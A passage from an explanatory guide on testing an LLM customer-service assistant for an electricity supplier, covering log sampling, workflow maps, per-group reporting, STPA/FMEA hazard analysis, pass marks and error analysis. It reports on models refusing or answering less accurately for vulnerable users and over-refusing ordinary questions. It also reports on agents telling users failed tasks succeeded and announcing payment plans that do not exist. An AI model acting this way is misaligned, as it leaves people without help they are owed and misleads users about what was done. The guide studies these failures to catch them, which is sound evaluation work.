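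hamel.dev recommends that the first batch of conversations the team reads cover different users and workflows. A random sample of 100 conversations from the supplier's traffic would contain about five with vulnerable customers, so the team should sample each group separately. It should also write down problems that have nothing to do with the model. In hamel.dev's example, a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link. The reader records the missing link even if the agent has no way to fetch it.

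### Reading logs without exposing customers

The supplier's conversations contain names, addresses, debts and sometimes medical details. UK and EU data protection law puts health information in a special category that organisations may use only on limited grounds. Mentioning a ventilator to get help in a power cut does not mean a customer has agreed to let a test team read about it. Before anyone opens the logs, the supplier should settle the legal basis for using them, who may read them and when it will delete the copies.

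Removing names and account numbers from the logs helps protect users' privacy, but it can also remove evidence of a fault. If the supplier blanked out every name, nobody reading the logs would discover that the assistant confuses family names with given names. Replacing each name with an invented one of the same form and order keeps that evidence. Automatic redaction will miss some identifying details ("the house opposite the school, my son's on oxygen"), so the team should let only a few people read the logs. For the permanent test set, the team can write new cases that reproduce a failure pattern without copying anyone's conversation.

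The supplier also needs to know who is in each group before it can compare them, but it can often use data it already holds. The message shows the customer's language. Billing records show who is in payment difficulty, and the supplier may already keep a register of customers with medical equipment. Subject to the same legal check, the system that holds these records can attach the single label "vulnerable" to a redacted trace without giving the reason. Better still, it can do the counting and release only the totals, leaving out any small enough to identify someone.

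The supplier should not guess customers' dialect or education from their messages. It can instead write the same test request in several ways. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, tested small and older models this way on six varieties of English and found that single constructions, such as "y'all" or a missing "is", could each account for at least 45% of the lost accuracy on the questions where they occurred. The supplier can put constructions that its own customers use into test messages without recording anyone's background. With their consent, it can also pay customers with disabilities or payment difficulties to try the assistant on invented accounts.

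A label that exists only for reporting should stay out of the model's input, because it may change the model's answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions and found that models answered some kinds of users less accurately. Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a foreign user with little education, compared with 3.6% with no biography. Those models are old now, but the experiment is easy to repeat. If the live assistant receives a vulnerability flag, the team can run the same cases with and without it.

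### Mapping a workflow

A workflow map begins before the user opens the product and ends when the job is done or has failed. The team first writes down the trigger and what information the user and the product each have at the start. It then lists the steps in order, including every point where a person may take over and what the user does with the answer. Beside each step, it notes what could go wrong and who could still catch it. Call-centre staff are well placed to help draft the map because they deal with the cases that went wrong. The team can then check the draft against traces and a few observed sessions.

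Here is the whole payment-plan workflow for the customer who owes £240:

| Step | Information available | What could go wrong | Where someone or something can still catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A bill arrives that the customer can't pay | The customer knows their budget; the supplier knows the balance | The customer doesn't ask for help | The supplier contacts customers after a missed payment |
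| 2. The customer opens the chat and proves who they are | Name, address, account number | The assistant finds no account, or the wrong one | Code compares the details; a person takes over after two failures |
| 3. The assistant reads the account | Balance, existing plans, medical-equipment flag | It misses the flag or an existing plan | A rule in the software sends flagged accounts to trained staff |
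| 4. The assistant asks what the customer can afford and looks up the policy | The customer's answer, the policy document | It skips the question or applies an old limit | The customer objects, if they know that they can |
| 5. The assistant offers six instalments of £40 and the customer agrees | The amounts, the dates, what the plan excludes | The customer agrees without understanding | The assistant asks for confirmation; nothing has changed yet |
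| 6. The assistant creates the plan | The billing system's response | The system times out, or creates two plans | Code reads the plan back before the assistant replies |
| 7. The assistant confirms the plan | The stored plan | It announces a plan that doesn't exist, or the screen cuts off a date | The billing system sends its own letter, or alerts staff if there is no plan |
| 8. The customer arranges payment | The chat message and the letter | They cancel the direct debit for current bills | The supplier contacts anyone who cancels soon after starting a plan |
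| 9. The first instalment falls due | The payment record | The customer misses it | Staff call before debt collection starts |

A handover to a person needs the same treatment as any other step. The supplier might require one when the customer can't afford any instalment, disputes the bill, depends on medical equipment or runs into a system failure. The map should show what information the person taking over receives, and what happens at eleven at night when nobody is available. If the assistant promises a call back and no one makes it, the conversation has failed, even if handing over was sensible.

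The map also shows where checks are easy. At step 6, code can find a missing plan in a second. After step 7, the supplier depends on the letter, an alert or the customer to reveal the problem, and the customer has little reason to suspect one. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the simulated users judged 56% of failed action tasks complete when the agent reported back. That fell to 27% once they saw what had changed on the site. Real customers may be more suspicious than the simulated users.

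The team needs to test step 8 with people. It can show customers the assistant's final message and ask what they would now do about their direct debit. If many say they would cancel it, the message has failed.

### Reporting results by group

Suppose the supplier tests two versions of the assistant on cases that resemble each group's real traffic. The failure counts below are monthly estimates based on the resulting pass rates.

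| Group | Conversations a month | Version A passes | A's failures | Version B passes | B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80,000 | 96% | 3,200 | 93% | 5,600 |
| Other languages | 15,000 | 80% | 3,000 | 92% | 1,200 |
| Vulnerable | 5,000 | 90% | 500 | 94% | 300 |
| All | 100,000 | 93.3% | 6,700 | 92.9% | 7,100 |

The bottom row weights each group by its share of conversations. For version A,

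0.80 × 96 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.05 × 90 = 93.3

Version A has the better average and 400 fewer failures a month. It fails 2,400 fewer conversations in English, but 1,800 more in other languages and 200 more with vulnerable customers. The average doesn't show that one in five customers writing in another language would get a failed conversation.

The average also depends on the mix of customers. If vulnerable customers stay at 5% and the share writing in other languages rises from 15% to about 17.7%, the two versions tie. Above that share, B leads. The supplier could pass it just by winning back people who had given up on the chat. If the team ran equal numbers of cases for each group and took a plain average, A would score 88.7% and B 93.0%. Any report of an average should therefore state its weights.

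The weighted average suits some purposes, such as estimating how many failed chats will turn into phone calls. It may be enough by itself if the groups have similar scores and failures harm them about equally. The worst group's score is better for finding out whether the product serves some customers badly. But it doesn't reflect changes in the other groups, and if there are many small groups, the lowest score may be due to chance. It also doesn't measure how much harm the failures do. Version A scores lowest for other languages, but its 500 failures with vulnerable customers could do more damage than its 3,000 failures in other languages. For a release decision, the supplier should see the average and every group's score, each with its margin of error.

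A group can also score well overall when a smaller group within it does poorly. If 750 of the 5,000 vulnerable customers write in a language other than English, version A could succeed for only 70% of them and 93.5% of the rest, and the group would still score 90%. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found the largest drop in accuracy for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers of English, so combinations like this are worth a separate set of cases.

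The release rule determines whether to release A or B, but the supplier may not have to accept either version as it stands. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing only the language of the conversation lowered the score by about one percentage point. Version A's score drops by 16 points, which suggests a particular fault. The team can sort the failed conversations by the workflow step where they first went wrong. If most of them fail at the identity check, fixing that step might give the supplier a version A that works in every language.

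## Finding the failures that would matter most

A simple count of failed conversations gives a misquoted tariff the same weight as a missed medical emergency. The electricity supplier can't test for every possible failure equally thoroughly, so it needs a list that ranks them by severity. Two methods from safety engineering can help build this list. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a harm and works back to the actions that could cause it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the steps of a workflow and identifies how each could go wrong. Some practitioners disagree with this approach and prefer to read real failures before they plan any tests, as the next section discusses, but the supplier can't reasonably wait until a customer on a ventilator is harmed before testing for that failure.

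### Working back from a harm

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) adapts STPA to everyday software that contains a machine-learning model. The supplier could apply the method's four steps to its power-cut workflow.

The first step is to name the losses, meaning events that someone affected by the product wants to avoid. Here the loss is that a customer who depends on a ventilator dies or is injured. A hazard is a condition that can lead to a loss. In this case, the ventilator is running on its battery and the customer doesn't know whom to call. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint, which is that every such customer learns about the supplier's emergency line in time to use it.

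Next, the team draws the control structure, which shows who or what can act on whom and what information comes back. The assistant tells the customer what to do, looks up faults and reads the register of medical equipment, and call-centre staff can take over the chat. The drawing may reveal that the register covers only the account holder, in which case the assistant would have no information about a child's oxygen machine unless someone mentioned it.

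In the third step, the team takes each action in the drawing and looks for ways it could be unsafe. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists four. For the action "send the customer to the emergency line", they might be:

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Constraint to test |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | A mother writes that her son is on oxygen. The account has no medical flag, so the assistant gives only a repair time | The assistant gives the number whenever a customer mentions powered medical equipment |
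| It happens when it shouldn't | The assistant sends the whole street to the line, and the people who need it have to queue | The assistant does not send customers who are in no danger |
| It comes too late or out of order | The assistant insists on an identity check first, and the customer fails it twice | The number appears in the first reply after the customer mentions the equipment |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The chat closes after ten minutes of silence, before a member of staff has answered | The chat stays open until staff answer or the customer leaves |

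The last step is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. In the first row, the register may be out of date, or the system prompt may use the word "ventilator" and the model may not connect that with "on oxygen". Each cause suggests a different version of the test. One would use an account with no medical flag, a fault at that address and a message that mentions the oxygen only in passing. Code can then check whether the assistant's first reply contains the right phone number.

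STPA is especially good at revealing accidents in which every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Tested alone, the device would have worked, but on ferries the motion of the boat triggered it. The cars couldn't drive off, and the ferry system stopped running until enough tow trucks arrived.

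For a product team, the method has two weaknesses: it doesn't rank dangers by likelihood, and the list of them can become very long. Hong and colleagues analysed a simple chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. With GPT-4o's help, they identified 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50, then designed safeguards for three. The model generated the hazards in a few minutes for under $2, but the researchers still had to decide which ones mattered. They warn that developers may rely too heavily on the model's suggestions. The supplier would do better to start with two or three severe losses than to include every minor annoyance.

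### Working forward from each step

FMEA asks four things about each step of a workflow: how it could fail, what would happen then, why it might fail and what would reveal the failure. The team scores severity, frequency of occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, where a 10 for detection means that the failure is very unlikely to come to light. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number:

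risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The supplier's staff might score three failures like this:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant quotes the wrong tariff | 3 | 7 | 4 | 84 |
| It creates a payment plan on the wrong terms | 6 | 4 | 6 | 144 |
| It fails to send a medically dependent customer to the emergency line in a power cut | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |

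The ranking looks sensible, but a change to one score can make it misleading. Suppose the supplier adds a nightly scan that finds missed emergencies in the day's chats. The detection score for the third failure might fall from 9 to 3, which would lower its risk priority number to 60 and put it last, even though the scan runs hours after the customer needed help. Detection should lower the number only if it comes early enough for someone to prevent the harm.

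The ten-point scale also lets the worst possible outcome count for at most ten times as much as the mildest, but few people would say that a death is only ten times as bad as a misquoted tariff.

FMEA examines steps one at a time, so it can miss failures caused by interactions between the parts of a system. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), practitioners who reviewed the method noticed that it offers no systematic way to think about how people interact with a machine-learning system. An FMEA of the power-cut workflow might cover a wrong phone number but miss the jammed line that results when the assistant gives the right number to too many people.

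*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applies both methods to a tool that generates images for artists. It analyses how developers prepare the training data, how the model works with its content filters and how a filmmaker might use the tool. Across the three analyses, FMEA identified 47 failures and STPA identified 47 unsafe actions. Both showed that a filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove new English words. Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for the filtering rules might deliver them too late for the product team to use.

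Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, so neither method was clearly faster. People disagree about how much work STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas write that it found everything the older methods found and more, in much less time, but they created the method. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls it labour-intensive and sees the effort required as the main limit on its use. None of these works shows which method better predicts the failures of a live LLM product. Rismani and colleagues say that this is difficult to check because the failures have not happened yet. The supplier could reasonably use STPA for the few harms it fears most and FMEA for the ordinary steps of all four workflows.

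### What companies chose to test

The Global AI Assurance Pilot (2025) shows how organisations chose which risks to test. It matched 17 applications with 16 testing firms, though one firm, Ragas, only gave advice. Sixteen of the applications were live, including seven that were in beta or open only to selected users, and one was still in testing. AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the Singapore regulator IMDA, reports the results in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

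Inaccuracy, including incomplete and inconsistent answers, was the most common concern, with 15 applications in the report's chart. Breaches of rules specific to the application and unsafe content followed with nine each, and then damage to reputation and unfair bias with five each. The details varied a good deal:

| Application | A risk the deployer prioritised | How the testers approached it |
|---|---|---|
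| Changi General Hospital: summaries of medical reports | Wrong facts or wrong advice on follow-up examinations | Compared the extracted facts with an expert's, and the advice with the medical guideline |
| Changi Airport: visitor assistant | Refusing questions that it should answer | Measured the share of refusals that were unjustified |
| MIND Interview: recruitment tool | Unfair bias | Compared outcomes by sex, by race and by both together |
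| Fourtitude: customer-service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia | Content that offends religious, cultural or racial sensitivities | Wrote hostile prompts specific to Malaysia |

A general measure of accuracy may not be enough in a case like the hospital's, because a standard summary score can give every fact the same weight. If a colonoscopy report contains 20 facts and the summary omits only the number of polyps, the summary would score 95%, but AI Verify Foundation notes that this one omission might invalidate the whole summary for the hospital. The airport, by contrast, worried about excessive caution, because an assistant that refuses every doubtful question will rarely say anything false but will leave travellers without help.

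Fourtitude's chatbot is the most similar to the electricity assistant because Fourtitude's clients include utilities, but its example of a priority risk concerns offensive content, not bills. The electricity supplier therefore can't copy another company's list of risks, even one from the same industry.

The pilot is better evidence of which failures companies fear than of which failures actually occur, because the organisers did not ask to see the test results. Twelve applications were for staff, and twelve had a person checking the work. Only three used a model to direct a sequence of actions, which may be why wrongly executed transactions are not among the leading risks.

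Some of the report's counts are also inconsistent. In the text, 14 applications use model judges, 13 use human review and 10 use rule-based checks, but the table's totals are 13, 14 and 9. According to the summary, the most common kind of test data is written for the particular application, but in the chart simulated scenarios are more common, by 10 to 9. These differences are too small to affect the main findings, but the exact order is unreliable.

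### Using ready-made lists of risks

Companies in the pilot narrowed down their risks in two ways. Some began with a published framework and rated each risk in it, which made their choices easier to justify to a regulator. Others, including the airport and Fourtitude, began with what mattered to the organisation and the people affected. AI Verify Foundation found the second way faster, but companies may have to justify their choices afterwards.

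IMDA's Starter Kit, which draws on the pilot, combines the two. A team lists the common uses of its application, checks which of five risks apply to each, and decides which of those are serious enough to test thoroughly. It then sets its pass marks, runs the tests and assesses the results. For the electricity assistant, the five risks might look like this:

- **Hallucination and inaccuracy:** the assistant invents a rule about late payment.
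- **Bias in decision making:** it offers shorter, harder payment plans to customers who write in Polish.
- **Undesirable content:** it insults a customer who is behind with their bills.
- **Data leakage:** it tells a former partner the customer's new address.
- **Vulnerability to adversarial prompts:** a customer persuades it to cancel a debt by claiming to be a manager.

IMDA also list factors that raise severity or likelihood. Severity is higher when an application is open to the public, serves vulnerable people or connects to other systems. Likelihood rises with open-ended questions, complex tasks, a large volume of output and a lack of human oversight. The electricity assistant has nearly all of these, which justifies testing it thoroughly. The factors are less useful for ranking its failures, because most describe the application as a whole.

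The missed emergency doesn't fit easily under any of the five headings. The assistant's reply could be true, polite and free of private data and still not tell the customer whom to call. The kit covers applications that generate text, such as question-answering and summarisation tools, and IMDA plans to extend it as systems that take actions become more common. The supplier can use the five risks to look for gaps after it has worked through its own workflows.

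In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) recommend collecting risks from existing frameworks and laws, working out how each would appear in the organisation's own products, and checking the result with legal, product, technical and compliance staff. They would split a risk into smaller categories only if the parts need different remedies. Priorities depend on the product, so a maker of aerospace parts may care little about hateful content but a great deal about invented technical details, while the maker of a companion chatbot may have the opposite priorities. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, chose three main categories for its own list, which were undesirable content, specialised advice (such as medical or legal advice) and political content, which could undermine trust in a neutral public service.

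GovTech then tested two public chatbots as complete applications. It wrote 1,600 basic prompts and generated another 33,600 by applying attack templates to them. The safety score is the share of prompts that receive a safe response. Goh and colleagues report that the tests exposed problems before launch, but they give no scores, so readers can't tell how much the method improved either chatbot. They caution that a perfect score does not mean zero risk and that the score doesn't measure usefulness.

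That second warning matters for the electricity supplier, because GovTech often treats a refusal as a safe response. This makes sense if someone asks a government chatbot for medical advice. But if a customer writes that the power is off and their oxygen machine is on battery, replying "I can't help with medical questions" is the failure the supplier fears most.

### Ranking failures by frequency and severity

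Once the supplier has a list of failures, it can estimate how many times each one happens in a month and multiply that by the severity of one instance. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a similar extension of FMEA that ranks failures by criticality, usually a combination of severity and probability. Using counts and an open-ended severity scale preserves large differences between failures that the ten-point scores would compress.

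Suppose the supplier gives a wrongly quoted tariff a severity of 1, a payment plan on the wrong terms 20, and a missed emergency 1,000. About 500 conversations a month are with medically dependent customers in a power cut. The assistant fails to send 1% of these customers to the emergency line, or about five a month.

| Failure | Failures a month | Severity | Monthly harm | Monthly harm if a missed emergency has severity 100 |
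|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tariff quoted | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Payment plan on the wrong terms | 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Medically dependent customer not sent to the emergency line in a power cut | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 500 |

The missed emergency ranks first if its severity is above 800 and last if it is below 400. Nobody can measure severity that precisely. A nurse, an accountant and a customer who uses a ventilator might easily give values that differ by a factor of ten.

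The frequency is uncertain too. If the true failure rate were 0.3% instead of 1%, the monthly harm would be 1,500 even at the higher severity, and the missed emergency would again rank last. Telling those two rates apart takes far more test cases than most teams expect, as a later section explains.

The calculation works better for ordinary failures. A payment plan on the wrong terms ranks above a wrong tariff as long as the supplier considers it at least ten times as bad, which seems reasonable when the customer may miss payments they never agreed to. For failures like these, the supplier can use the ranking to decide how much to test each one. It should try a low and a high value for every severity and note which failures change position.

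### Why severe harms need their own limit

The three results add up to a total monthly harm of 11,000. If a new version halved the number of wrong tariffs but missed six emergencies a month instead of five, the two versions would appear equally good. The drop in wrong tariffs would lower the total by 1,000, and the extra missed emergency would raise it by 1,000. If a missed emergency had a severity of only 100, it would take ten more of them to cancel out the improvement in tariffs.

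A single total therefore lets the supplier trade one customer's safety for other customers' convenience. The supplier can correct a bill and apologise, but it can't undo a death. Raising the severity to 10,000 would increase the amount of convenience needed to offset the harm, but the total would still allow the trade.

The alternative is a separate limit that good results elsewhere cannot offset. IMDA call this a "hard-gate" and recommend one for severe or irreversible harm. Their example is Litmus, the testing service GovTech developed after its pilot. Litmus offers 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% safe responses, so an application could pass with 80 unsafe ones. But a single response that gives harmful specialised advice or could mislead citizens calls for investigation and a fix, whatever the overall score.

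The supplier could similarly block the release of any version that fails to give the emergency number in any test that requires it. It already has a rule about announcing payment plans that don't exist. The team puts both failures at the top of the test list, whatever their monthly harm, and ranks the others below them.

Meeting a limit of zero shows only that the assistant handled the cases in the test, and IMDA acknowledge that an application may still fail in unusual ones. The easiest way to meet the limit is to send every customer with a power cut to the emergency line, so the supplier also needs a limit on unnecessary referrals, as the STPA table suggested. It should keep the number of such limits small, because staff will probably start looking for exceptions if 40 different failures can each block a release.

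### What the law and NIST expect

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. Testing must show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider must set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit this purpose, then test the system against them before putting it on the market or into service. It must also consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups.

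As of December 2026, Article 9 does not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. It postponed the duties for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, to December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The duties for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery, will apply from August 2, 2028. The delay gives the standards bodies time to publish detailed standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Providers that follow those standards will be presumed to comply with the Act.

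Article 9 covers systems like the recruitment tool in the pilot. It probably doesn't cover the electricity assistant, even if the supplier has customers in the EU. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of electricity and systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not systems that answer questions about bills. If the assistant began assessing which customers were likely to repay their debts, the supplier would need legal advice.

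In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends choosing measures for the most significant risks first and testing in conditions similar to those of actual use. NIST's companion profile for generative AI warns against drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests. The framework also recommends that organisations document the risks they will not or cannot measure. For the electricity supplier, one such risk is that a power cut also brings down the mobile network, so a customer may have the right emergency number but be unable to call it. Testing the assistant will not show how often that happens.

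## Choosing measures and pass marks

The electricity supplier wants its assistant to be helpful, but most people discover that they disagree about what that means only when they have to mark a conversation. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who called a meeting to settle what the team was evaluating. The designers and product managers had been discussing the user's experience, while the AI engineers had been discussing something else. The team chose groundedness, which is whether the customer's own documents support the answer, largely because it was the option people rejected least.

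The team had no plan for using the score. When the practitioner asked whether they would withdraw the product if it scored badly, nobody answered. Of the 19 people interviewed, 17 had trouble turning results into improvements, partly because a low score for a broad quality doesn't show what to fix.

### Turning "helpful" into a measure

The team starts by defining what it wants to measure in terms of what the customer needs to get done. For a customer who can't pay £240 at once and wants a way to pay it off, "helpful" could mean leaving with a payment plan that the company really offers and that the customer can afford and understand.

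Next, the team describes what counts as failure, precisely enough for two people to mark the same conversation alike. Anthropic use this as a test of a good task, saying that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict. The team can then choose a metric for each part, set a pass mark and record who set it and why.

| Part of "helpful" | What counts as failure | Metric | Pass mark | Whose judgement |
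|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan exists | The assistant announces a plan that is not in the billing system | Number of failed cases | 0 | Director of customer service: a false promise can lead to debt collection |
| The customer can afford it | The assistant doesn't ask what they can pay, or proposes more than that | Share of cases that pass | 98% | A debt adviser and the head of collections |
| The customer understands it | They can't say whether the plan covers current bills | Share of people in a user test who answer correctly | 90% | Head of customer service: call-centre staff achieve about 90% |

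The last column is there because a product's builders and users may disagree about what is good. One team in the interviews thought its chatbot's tone was fine, but a young Black woman who tried it found it patronising. Another team keeps a card with each metric's definition, so that nobody has to reconstruct the reasoning later. If a pass mark has no name or reason beside it, nobody can tell whether lowering it from 98% to 95% corrects a mistake or just allows a delayed product to launch.

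A metric should also fall when the answers get worse, and some popular ones barely do. In *EvalSense*, Dejl and Pearson (2026) tested this on medical notes that language models had written from 120 conversations between doctors and patients. They had a model reword the notes, make small changes to their content or change their meaning significantly. The model-based methods' scores had average correlations of 0.92 or more with the severity of the changes. The correlation was 0.05 for ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs a text shares with a reference text. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, ranked Llama 3.1 8B first of six models, while the judge that best tracked the severity of the changes ranked it last.

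Because a model made the changes, real errors may be harder for a judge to notice. But the supplier can easily repeat the check by taking 20 good explanations of a payment plan, deleting the sentence about current bills from each and seeing whether the scores drop.

The right pass mark also depends on what the test is for. Hamel.dev warns that a team passing 100% of its tests is probably not challenging its product, and that a 70% pass rate may be more informative. Anthropic says tests of what an agent can't yet do well should start with a low pass rate, while tests of what it already does should stay near 100%. The supplier's check for missing plans protects customers, so a perfect score is no reason to make it harder.

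### One outcome, with constraints and limits

GitHub hosts software code and scans it for passwords and keys that developers have left in by accident. Many strings look like credentials but aren't, and each false alarm wastes a developer's time. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* (August 2026) describes how a team evaluated an LLM-based system for reducing those false alarms. The team began with a product question: could the system reduce false alarms and still catch enough real credentials to be safe in security work?

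To answer it, the team put its measures into three tiers:

- **The outcome to improve** was the number of false alarms, along with precision, the share of alerts that are real.
- **The safety constraint** was recall, the share of real credentials that the system still reports. A version could advance only if any fall in recall stayed within a range set beforehand.
- **The operating limits** covered latency (the time a check takes), cost, reliability and whether the system would work in production.

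The team then chose the version that removed the most false alarms among those that met the constraint and the limits. GitHub illustrates the record-keeping with three invented runs. The starting version has a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.78. A new prompt gives 0.75 and 0.77, and a different model gives 0.74 and 0.80. If the team allowed no fall in recall, it would have to reject the new prompt even though it has the highest precision. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* describes a real example of this trade-off, in which an earlier prompting technique improved precision but slightly lowered recall.

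Precision can't replace both measures. Suppose a scanner raises 1,000 alerts, of which 400 are real, and a filter removes 95% of the 600 false ones, leaving 30. If the filter keeps all the real ones, precision is 400/430, or 93.0%. If it also discards 40 of the real ones, precision is 360/390, or 92.3%. Leaving 40 leaked credentials unreported therefore lowers precision by less than one percentage point.

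The team made one major change at a time so that it could tell whether an improvement came from the prompt or the model. It also read samples of the errors and sorted them by likely source: model, prompt, input, pipeline, dataset or label. In one recurring error, the model assessed a nearby string that looked more like a secret instead of the one it was asked about, which suggested a problem with how the prompt or input presented the string. After repeated rounds, the system produced 95% fewer false alarms on the offline dataset, while recall stayed within its permitted range.

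That result was enough to justify an online experiment, which is how GitHub used it, but it doesn't prove that developers will see 95% fewer false alarms. Live code may contain different kinds of mistakes from the offline dataset. The team also improved the system against that dataset over many rounds, and GitHub mention no separate set kept back for a final check, so the system may do better on those examples than on new ones. Some labels may also have been wrong, which the next section discusses. GitHub also don't publish the recall figure or how far they allowed recall to fall, so readers can't judge how many more real credentials the improved system misses.

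Even if the filter worked just as well on live code, its precision would depend on the share of alerts that were real. If only 100 of the 1,000 alerts in the example were real, the filter would leave 45 false ones, and precision would be 69%.

The constraint needs its own test cases, as an earlier result shows. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* (June 2026) reports that the system removed 75.76% of a set of alerts that customers had confirmed as false, against a target of 65%. A filter that discarded every alert would have scored 100% on that set. GitHub says detection stayed strong but gives no figure. The two posts describe their test data differently, so the difference between 76% and 95% shouldn't be read as progress.

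For payment plans, the supplier's outcome could be the share of customers asking for a plan who get a helpful one, as defined above. The constraints would include no missing plans and no missed emergencies. The operating limits might be a reply within eight seconds in 95% of cases and a maximum cost of 20p per conversation.

### Error analysis

The supplier's table contains only failures that somebody thought of. Error analysis finds others by reading traces, noting what went wrong and grouping the notes into types of failure. Husain and Shankar's method on hamel.dev has five steps:

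1. **Collect about 100 varied traces.** A team without traffic can run invented requests through the product.
2. **Read at least the first 30 without AI help.** Someone who knows the subject and the users writes a free note about anything that makes the product less useful. Early suggestions from an AI agent could bias the reader. It is usually enough to note the first failure in each trace, because later ones often follow from it.
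3. **Group the notes.** A model can propose groups, but a person has to check them. In hamel.dev's example, a model might file an app that crashes after login and a login that takes too long under "login issues", though they are quite different problems.
4. **Count the failures in each group.**
5. **Continue until new traces teach nothing.** An agent can now search the remaining traces for similar failures, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion. The reader stops when new traces neither reveal a new type of failure nor change an existing one. If they still do after 100 traces, the reading goes on.

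Suppose the supplier's reader writes "doesn't say the direct debit has to carry on", "customer thinks everything is covered now" and "created the plan before she said yes". The first two notes go in one group, "doesn't explain what the plan excludes", and the third goes in another. After 100 traces, the first group has 17 failures and the second has 4.

Hamel.dev recommends noting failures without trying to explain them, and looking for causes only after the team has decided which problems to fix. This makes the notes better and lets the reader get through more traces. When the team does look for causes, it can use GitHub's list of six sources. If the system prompt never told the assistant to explain what a plan excludes, adding that instruction may fix most of the 17 failures. Hamel.dev advises making such obvious fixes before building an automated test. Creating a plan without consent happened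 only 4 times but is more serious, and code can check for it from then on.

The counts help set priorities, but they are not failure rates. The team chose the traces for variety, and an agent then looked for more of the same failures, so 17 out of 100 does not mean that 17% of live conversations fail this way. Estimating that rate would require a random sample.

According to hamel.dev, teams usually repeat the exercise every two to four weeks with at least 100 new traces, and look at 10 to 20 a week in between. For a team just starting out, the minimum is half an hour reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change.

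### When reviewers change their standard

People often revise their idea of a good answer as they read outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) called this criteria drift. In the study, nine practitioners used a tool that suggested criteria and turned them into automatic checks. While using it, they gave good or bad marks to lists of names that a model had extracted from 100 tweets.

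The participants' standards drifted. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two began by requiring every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model's output failed this test, they wanted to require it only of most items. One of the two also admitted marking some outputs as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks. The researchers describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading.

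Only nine people took part, and most were doing a task the researchers had supplied, with no real customer. Practitioners who knew what the names were for might have changed their minds less. The same thing could still happen at the supplier. A reviewer might pass every explanation that gives the correct dates, then read a conversation in which the customer cancels the direct debit, and realise that correct dates are not enough.

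That change improves the standard because the reviewer has learned something about customers. The proper-noun rule, however, changed because the model kept breaking it. If the supplier's reviewers changed their standard for that reason, they might start to accept plans created without clear consent because they had seen so many.

The supplier can revise the standard during error analysis if it records the date and reason for each change. Reviewers then need to mark the affected traces again. Otherwise, the pass rate might fall from 90% to 72% because the standard became stricter, and the team would look for a fault in the new version of the product. The supplier should stop changing the standard before it runs the tests that decide a release.

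### Whether to write the tests first

Criteria drift is one reason to read outputs before writing tests. Husain and Shankar (2025) offer another in *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, where their answer is "generally no". They argue that an LLM can fail in endlessly many ways, so a team that writes tests before it builds a feature will spend its time on imagined failures. They make an exception for specific constraints where success is already clear, such as never mentioning competitors.

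Anthropic instead recommends writing tests for a planned ability before the agent has it. Two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about an unusual case, and writing the test makes them settle it. A team that waits may have to work out what success means from a live system.

Hazard analysts also start early, but they do so to prevent harms that nobody has seen yet. Hong and colleagues chose STPA partly because a team can use it from the first stages of development. Nancy Leveson, in slides published by the systems engineering society INCOSE, recommends it for creating requirements before a detailed design exists. One practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues works this way and links every test to a requirement, so a failed test shows which requirement the product has broken.

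None of these sources compares the two orders on the same product, so the choice depends on which failures a team is trying to catch.

Reading traces first is the better way to find common failures. Hamel.dev describes chatbots that lose track because people split their text messages into several short pieces. People in a planning meeting could easily miss this problem, but anyone reading 30 traces would probably notice it. A random sample of 100 traces has a 99% chance of including a failure that affects 5% of conversations, and a 63% chance of including one that affects 1%.

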